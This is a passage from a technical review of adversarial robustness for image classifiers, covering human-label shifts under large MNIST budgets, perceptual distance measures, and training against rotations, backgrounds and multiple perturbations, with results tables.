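3. Change the original towards it, within a fixed limit. One version of the attack limits how many pixels change, and the other has an ℓ∞ budget.
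4. Ask people what they see.

Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label different from the original. For the digits whose label had changed, they compared the models' answers with the new human labels. The first row shows unaltered digits.

| Change | Digits with a new human label | Agreement, standard model | Agreement, robust model (ℓ∞ budget 0.3) | Agreement, robust model (ℓ2 budget 2) |
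|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| About 26 pixels on average, by any amount | 55% | 80% | 56% | 27% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% | 5% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% | 19% |

The robust models agreed with people less often than the standard model did on every kind of altered digit. The percentages come from small sets, since the automatic attack with a limit of 0.3 changed the human label of only 21 digits. When the researchers trained networks at a range of budgets, agreement with people fell as the budget grew. Even networks with a training budget below 0.1 did worse than the standard model, although people's labels seldom change within so small a limit.

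A model from 2019 is mathematically guaranteed to give at least 87% of the MNIST test digits their original label under any change within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. On the 100 digits that the automatic attack altered within this limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, and people saw a new digit in 88% of them. On these 50 digits, the model agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The guarantee is mathematically correct, but it also covers altered images whose correct label has changed.

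Such a model can still score well on the ordinary test set because MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so few of them resemble the altered ones. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and survives changes of 0.4, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Tramèr and colleagues use the term "overly robust features" for spurious features like this that a large budget leaves intact. Adversarial training can favour a background in much the same way. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training attacks made the models agree with people more often, but those with large budgets still did worse than the standard model.

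These budgets are far larger than those for photographs. A change of 0.4 is 102 brightness steps, compared with 4 on ImageNet, so the results do not show that the usual robust ImageNet models ignore changes of class. Tramèr and colleagues expect the problem to appear once networks can withstand larger changes, and they cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. A milder form may already exist, since the robust ImageNet models that Gavrikov and colleagues tested did far worse than people on low-contrast pictures, whose content depends on small differences in brightness.

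### Closeness in pixels and sameness of meaning

Norm-ball robustness is based on the assumption that pictures close together in pixel terms show the same thing. This assumption fails in two ImageNet examples from Tramèr and colleagues. Pasting a pineapple over a goldfinch takes an ℓ2 change of only 19, and replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry takes 22, although random noise of the same size is imperceptible. Shifting a sharp black-and-white edge by a single pixel takes about 26. A ball large enough to include this harmless shift therefore also includes changes that replace the object in other pictures. Enlarging the ball to gain geometric robustness would thus also require the model to ignore changes of class.

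A better measure of distance would have to place every picture of a goldfinch closer to other goldfinches than to anything else. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task. With it, a classifier could label every new picture correctly by comparing it with one labelled example of each class and choosing the nearest. Replacements for the norm ball can therefore only be approximations.

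One approach uses a neural network, such as DreamSim, to measure how similar two pictures look. DreamSim learned from a large set of human similarity judgements. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, object that such networks are themselves vulnerable to adversarial attacks. The set of pictures within a given DreamSim distance also has an irregular shape, which makes it hard to bring an attacked picture back within the limit, as PGD does at every step.

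Their alternative, Projected Displacement, measures how far a change moves a picture towards pictures of other classes. For a picture x, a change δ and reference pictures x̃ from all the other classes, it is

$$d(x,\delta) = \max_{\tilde x}\; \frac{\max(\langle \delta,\; \tilde x - x\rangle,\; 0)}{\tfrac12\,\|\tilde x - x\|_2^2}$$

The numerator is large if δ points towards x̃ and zero if δ points sideways or away. Moving a picture halfway to a reference picture gives a value of at least 1, the intended limit. Unlike a norm ball, the measure is anisotropic (it depends on the direction of a change as well as its size) and local (the same change can have different values for different pictures). On ImageNet the researchers used 50 reference pictures per class.

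They prove that an ideal version of the measure, based on the true boundaries between classes, never conflicts with correct labels, because any change that alters the true class reaches the limit. But computing the ideal version requires the correct label of every possible picture, which is what the classifier is supposed to predict. The practical version uses training pictures instead and has no such guarantee.

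Muthukumar and colleagues tested Projected Displacement on 5,000 ImageNet pictures with 30 kinds of corruption at five strengths, and compared the results with the differences between pictures of different classes. Many harmless corruptions were as large as these differences when measured in ℓ∞, so no ℓ∞ limit could separate the two. Projected Displacement and DreamSim could both separate them for most corruptions. Noise and blur mostly had low Projected Displacement even when strong, while severe fog, snow and loss of contrast tended to have high values.

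Existing models also appear more robust under this measure. At an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, four times the usual one, a large robust ConvNeXt had 25% accuracy under attack. When the researchers also kept the attacks within the new limit, its accuracy rose to 32%, and a large XCiT's rose from 4% to 17%. They produced these attacks with the standard method and then adjusted them to fit the limit, so attacks designed for the new measure would probably lower these accuracies.

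None of the 30 corruptions is a rotation, shift or zoom, but the formula allows a rough estimate for these changes. If the reference picture has nothing in common with the change, the measure is roughly the square of the size of the change divided by the distance between the two pictures, with the whole ratio squared. Shifting a sharp edge by one pixel gives (26/130)², or 0.04, far below the limit. A rotation that alters the pixels as much as swapping in a different photograph gives about 1. Small geometric changes would therefore probably count as harmless, and large ones as possible changes of class.

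The basic measure handles new backgrounds poorly because it counts background pixels as well as the object's. Suppose the object fills half the picture, the new background comes from a reference picture of another class, and the two pictures differ equally in both halves. Replacing the background then covers half of the difference between them, which gives a value of 1, the same as moving the whole picture halfway to the other class. A variant avoids this by counting only the object's pixels, which another network outlines automatically. In one example, corrupting only the background gave a value of 1.4 under the basic measure and 0 under the variant, while corrupting only the object gave 0.68 and 1.78 respectively. The variant depends on the outline, and an error in it would make part of the object count as background.

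## Training against several kinds of change at once

Tramèr and Boneh proved that this conflict exists in an artificial task. For photographs, the evidence comes from networks trained to withstand more than one kind of change. Most of the training methods keep the min-max objective and enlarge the set of permitted changes to include rotations or new backgrounds. The methods differ in how much they reduce clean accuracy, how much computing time they need, and whether the network also resists pixel attacks.

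### Rotations and shifts

The simplest defence is to give every training picture a random rotation and shift. Engstrom and colleagues compared it with worst-of-10 training, which handles each picture as follows:

1. Make ten copies, each with a random rotation and shift within the permitted limits.
2. Compute the network's loss on all ten.
3. Update the weights using only the copy with the highest loss.

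This takes ten forward passes through the network and one backward pass (to compute the gradient) instead of one of each, so training takes roughly six times as long. In the table, "worst case" is the percentage accuracy under the worst of the 775 rotations and shifts on the grid.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, worst case | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
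| Standard | 92.6 | 2.8 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| Random rotations and shifts | 90.0 | 58.9 | 66.0 | 32.9 |
| Worst of 10 | 91.3 | 69.2 | 76.1 | 52.8 |
| Worst of 10, wider limits | 91.0 | 71.2 | 74.6 | 50.2 |

On ImageNet, training with random rotations and shifts lowered clean accuracy by 10 points and raised worst-case accuracy by only 1.5 points. Worst-of-10 training raised worst-case accuracy by 21 points without lowering clean accuracy. This is likely because a single random draw usually misses the few transformations that cause errors. Ten draws include them much more often, so training concentrates on the hard cases.

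The same researchers also tried majority voting. The software makes several copies of the test picture, each rotated by up to 15° and shifted by up to 5% of its size, and returns the label that the network gives most often. If few transformations cause errors, most copies should get the right label. Voting needs no retraining, but with ten copies each answer takes ten times the computation. Together with worst-of-10 training, it raised worst-case accuracy to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet, though the ImageNet result is only about 3 points higher than with worst-of-10 training alone.

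### Penalties for changed answers

Worst-of-10 training lowers the loss on a transformed copy but never compares the network's outputs for the copy and the original. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, added a term that does:

$$L(\theta, x', y) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x'),\, f(x)\big)$$

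Here x′ is the transformed copy, f gives the network's probabilities and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero if they are identical. For example, if a network with two classes gives probabilities of 90% and 10% for the original and 60% and 40% for the copy, the divergence is 0.31, so the penalty is positive even though the predicted class is the same.

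Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number images from street photographs. They also tested a group-equivariant network.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, worst case | SVHN, clean | SVHN, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1 | 9.5 | 95.5 | 18.9 |
| Random rotations and shifts | 89.9 | 58.3 | 94.0 | 82.6 |
| Random, with penalty | 89.3 | 73.5 | 96.2 | 90.7 |
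| Worst of 10 | 91.8 | 71.2 | 96.0 | 90.4 |
| Worst of 10, with penalty | 90.4 | 77.5 | 96.1 | 92.7 |
| Equivariant network, random rotations | 93.1 | 71.6 | 95.1 | 84.9 |

On CIFAR-10, adding the penalty to worst-of-10 training cut the worst-case error from 28.8% to 22.5% but raised the error on clean pictures from 8.2% to 9.6%. Even the version that needs the least computation, which uses one random copy per picture, had better worst-case accuracy than worst-of-10 training without the penalty. The researchers chose λ by its results on the test pictures, which slightly overstates the penalty's benefit, but the penalty helped over a wide range of λ values.

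They also proved that a classifier can be geometrically robust without reducing clean accuracy. The proof assumes that all pictures fall into separate groups, each containing slightly rotated versions of one picture, and that the probability of each label is the same throughout a group. It also assumes unlimited data and a flexible enough network. Under these assumptions, the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss also has the lowest ordinary loss, because the exact tilt of a picture carries no information about its class. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, a single input can lie within the pixel budget of inputs from both classes.

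SVHN roughly meets these conditions, since house numbers appear at various angles, and clean accuracy rose there. The small loss on CIFAR-10 does not contradict the theorem, which assumes unlimited data. In practice, training also searches 30° to either side of every picture, even those already tilted, so the groups overlap. The theorem covers only rotations and shifts, so it does not rule out a conflict with pixel robustness.

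### Pixel attacks and rotations together

For each training picture, Tramèr and Boneh made one copy with a pixel attack and one with a rotation and shift. Their "average" strategy trains on both copies, and their "max" strategy trains only on the one with the higher loss. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, half the usual one. The last column gives the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly under both attacks.

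| Training | Clean | Pixel attack | Rotation and shift | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.7 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| Pixel attacks only | 92.0 | 71.0 | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| Rotations and shifts only | 94.9 | 0.0 | 82.5 | 0.0 |
| Average strategy | 93.6 | 67.8 | 78.2 | 65.2 |
| Max strategy | 93.1 | 69.6 | 75.2 | 65.7 |

A network trained only on pixel attacks has almost no resistance to rotation and shift, and vice versa. A network trained on both is 1 to 3 percentage points less accurate under pixel attack than one trained only on pixel attacks, and 4 to 7 points less accurate under rotation and shift than one trained only on those. With 1,000 test pictures, the smallest of these differences could be due to chance. The network trained on both is slightly more accurate on unaltered pictures than the one trained only on pixel attacks, perhaps because the rotations made its training pictures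 more varied.

If there were no conflict, one network could reach up to 71.0% in the last column on CIFAR-10, the lower of the two specialised networks' scores. The best jointly trained network reached 65.7%. On MNIST the limit is 91.4%, and the best network reached 83.8%. The conflict therefore appears in real pictures, but it is much milder than in the artificial task, where the average error over the two attacks is at least about 42.5%. The best jointly trained networks had average errors of 27% on CIFAR-10 and 12% on MNIST.

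The jointly trained networks classified every training picture correctly, so the shortfall arises only on new pictures. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised more because they failed to find features that resist both attacks. If so, more training data might reduce the shortfall, as it does for pixel robustness alone. The computation needed is harder to reduce, because it grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

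A network that resists each attack separately may not resist a mixture of them. Tramèr and Boneh combined two attacks and scaled down the limit on each so that the mixture stayed within a single budget, for example a rotation of up to 15° with a pixel change of up to 2/255. Such mixtures lowered the accuracy of the "max" network from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. A photograph taken with a tilted, noisy camera also combines several changes, though they are not chosen to cause errors.

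Joint training can also appear to work when it has failed. On MNIST, the researchers trained a network against three kinds of pixel attack, with ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets. Like the robust MNIST network whose filters they had inspected, it learned to ignore faint pixels. The gradient at such a pixel is zero, so PGD has no direction to follow and misses errors that other attacks find. Under attacks that do not use gradients, the network's accuracy across all three budgets was 52%.

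### Swapped backgrounds

The background equivalent of random rotation is pasting each training object onto a random scene. Xiao and colleagues did this with their nine-class version of ImageNet. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks trained on four sets of pictures, with the background gap in the last column.

| Training pictures | Original photographs | Same-class backgrounds | Random backgrounds | Gap |
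|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 20.2 |
| Objects on same-class backgrounds | 75.0 | 74.4 | 51.4 | 23.0 |
| Objects on random backgrounds | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | −0.2 |
| Four times as many photographs | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 14.3 |

Training on random backgrounds removed the gap but lowered accuracy on original photographs by almost 13 points. Most of this loss probably comes from the pasting, because the network trained on objects with same-class backgrounds also lost 11 points, even though its backgrounds were as informative as the originals. Better cut-outs, or a mixture of pasted and original pictures, might recover much of the loss.

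Xiao and colleagues also found that adversarial training with pixel attacks did not reduce the gap, but more data reduced it slightly. On images with random backgrounds, the network trained on four times as many photographs was still 4 percentage points more accurate than the network trained on random backgrounds, because it was a much better classifier overall. These experiments treated swapped backgrounds and pixel attacks separately, so they do not show how much accuracy a network would lose if trained on both.

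### Background attacks and masks

Another way to discourage use of the background is to attack only the background during training. In *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification*, Rothberg, Chen and colleagues (2019) ran PGD only on the pixels outside a box around the object. On nine pictures, the attack reduced the average probability an Inception v3 network assigned to the correct class from 71% to 0.02%.

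They then trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacking everything except the middle of each picture with a budget of 0.3, far above the usual one for CIFAR-10. Their results are average losses, where lower is better:

| CIFAR-10 training | Clean pictures | Attack on the background | Attack on the whole picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.214 | 2.96 | 54.00 |
| Attacks on the whole picture | 0.405 | 0.52 | 2.34 |
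| Attacks on the background | 0.211 | 0.23 | 45.37 |

Training on background attacks did not hurt performance on clean pictures, but it protected the network only against changes to the background. An attacker who could also change the object still defeated the network completely. The loss of 2.34 for ordinary adversarial training is also poor, since a network that gave each of the ten classes a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.30. The tests did not include new scenes, such as a car on snow, so resistance to pixel changes in the background may not carry over to them.

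A mask removes the background by setting every pixel outside the object to black. Vaishnavi, Cong and colleagues (2019), in *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, applied masks to small pictures of ten kinds of object from MS-COCO, a collection whose objects people have outlined. Masking raised the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained VGG-19 from 61.5% to 72.9% and its accuracy under attack from 30.8% to 53.6%. A standard network's accuracy under attack rose only from 2.3% to 3.0%.

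These figures are an upper bound on how much masks can help. Vaishnavi and colleagues assumed that the correct mask is always available and did not let the attacker alter the masked pixels, so the attacker could not change the object's silhouette, which helps to identify it. In practice, another network would have to find the object, and an attacker could target that network too.

Masks look more promising against ordinary changes of scene, because a perfect mask keeps the new background from reaching the classifier. They may also reduce accuracy only slightly. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, a network trained and tested on objects against black backgrounds reached 84.2% accuracy, compared with 86.0% for one trained and tested on the original photographs. But the researchers had removed badly cut-out objects from the test set by hand, so automatic masks would probably do worse.

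### Models of how pictures vary

Rotations, pixel changes and new background colours all fit one general formula. Alexander Robey, Hamed Hassani and George Pappas proposed it in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020), and Robey develops it in his thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(\theta,\, G(x,\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

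A "model of natural variation" is a function G that changes a picture x according to a setting δ. For a pixel attack, G adds δ to the picture. For a rotation, δ is the angle, and for a plain background, δ is the amount of red, green and blue in the background color. When there is no known formula for the change, as with snow, an image-translation network can learn G from a set of sunny pictures and a set of snowy ones, which don't need to show the same scenes.

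The thesis compares three ways to train with G. The first trains on the worst of several random settings, like worst-of-10 training, the second follows the gradient to search for a bad setting, and the third trains on all the random settings. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the changed test pictures. The last column uses a single random setting per picture, so the first and third methods are the same there.

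| Training pictures | Test pictures | Standard | Pixel attacks (PGD) | With G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, original background | Random background colours | 87.8 | 75.9 | 98.8 |
| Digits 0–4 on blue, 5–9 on red | All digits on red | 50.7 | 50.6 | 96.2 |
| Digit 0 on red, 1–9 on blue | All digits on red | 9.8 | 9.8 | 97.5 |
| SVHN, low contrast | High contrast | 35.2 | 32.9 | 60.2 |
| Traffic signs, dark | Bright | 65.0 | 67.6 | 78.5 |

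In the first row, the adversarially trained network did 12 points worse than the one trained normally when the background colour changed. The size of the gap is uncertain because another passage in the thesis gives both networks scores below 70% on the same test.

The next two rows test reliance on a spurious feature, colour. The 9.8% in the third row matches the share of zeros in the MNIST test set, so both networks apparently labelled every red digit "0". Adversarial training did not change this dependence on colour, which was already complete. Training with G nearly removed it.

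Gradient search was a poor way to choose the settings, reaching 40.7% in the SVHN contrast test compared with 60.2% for one random setting. The thesis attributes this to the search staying close to its starting point and finding less varied examples. Gradient search also works poorly for rotations and shifts at test time, although Yang and colleagues found it efficient for training against them.

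The method works only if someone knows in advance which change to expect. A learned G needs example pictures of that change, such as bright traffic signs, even if the classifier trains only on dark ones. The model would not cover an unusual background that nobody had thought of.

### Changes absent from training

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested how well training protects networks against changes it did not include. They trained networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and attacked them in six other ways: ℓ1 changes, smooth bending of the picture, changes to its JPEG-compressed form, fog, snow and a patterned noise called Gabor noise. The attacker chose the fog or snow to cause errors. For each attack, they added up a network's accuracy at six strengths and expressed the sum as a percentage of the total for networks trained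 against that attack. A network that scores 100 resists the attack as well as networks trained specifically against it.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average score on the six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.7% | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 | 83.9% | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞ budget of 32/255 | 70.8% | 31.8 |
| ℓ2 budget of about 4.7 | 82.3% | 46.8 |
| ℓ2 budget of about 9.4 | 76.8% | 50.7 |

Kang and colleagues concluded that existing defences give little robustness to unforeseen attacks. Their scores are more encouraging, since training with the usual ℓ∞ budget tripled the average score and lowered clean accuracy by 3 points. But even the best network was only about half as resistant as specialised ones, and a very large ℓ∞ budget reduced the benefit. Training against additional attacks did not easily improve on ℓ2 training.

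Bending is the attack most like a rotation or zoom. An ℓ2 network seemed to resist it well at small strengths but failed at larger ones, so a test at one mild strength would have been misleading. None of the six attacks changes the background, so good transfer to them is little evidence of how a network handles new backgrounds. ℓ2 training transferred best here, but it also most clearly increased background use in the tests by Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi.

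Transformations that involve no pixel attack seem easier to combine. Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang (*Beyond Lp Norms*, 2021) tested an ImageNet ResNet-50 on 24 of them, including shifts, rotations, changes of scale, noise, blur, fog and changes of brightness. They scored each test picture on the worst of 50 random versions of each transformation. The standard network averaged 21.4% accuracy across the 24 transformations. Training one network on all 24, with one chosen at random for each picture at every step, raised the average to 50.0%. They reported no loss of clean accuracy and little conflict between the transformations.

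Their networks also became somewhat resistant to transformations they were not trained on. But a network trained on only one transformation remained vulnerable to many others, especially those of a different type, such as blur after training on rotation. The researchers therefore trained on all 24.

Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang found that training on a single random version of each picture worked about as well as worst-of-10 training and took a sixth of the computation. On ImageNet, however, Engstrom and colleagues found that random rotations and shifts barely improved worst-case accuracy. The results could differ because Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang used a smaller network and a ten-class subset, and usually varied one transformation at a time instead of combining rotation with shifts.

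Their claim about clean accuracy also depends on the baseline, which they trained without random crops or other changes. It reached 68.4% on unaltered ImageNet pictures, against 76.0% for the standard ResNet-50 that Engstrom and colleagues used. Ordinary training recipes may therefore already provide part of the benefit of training on 24 transformations.
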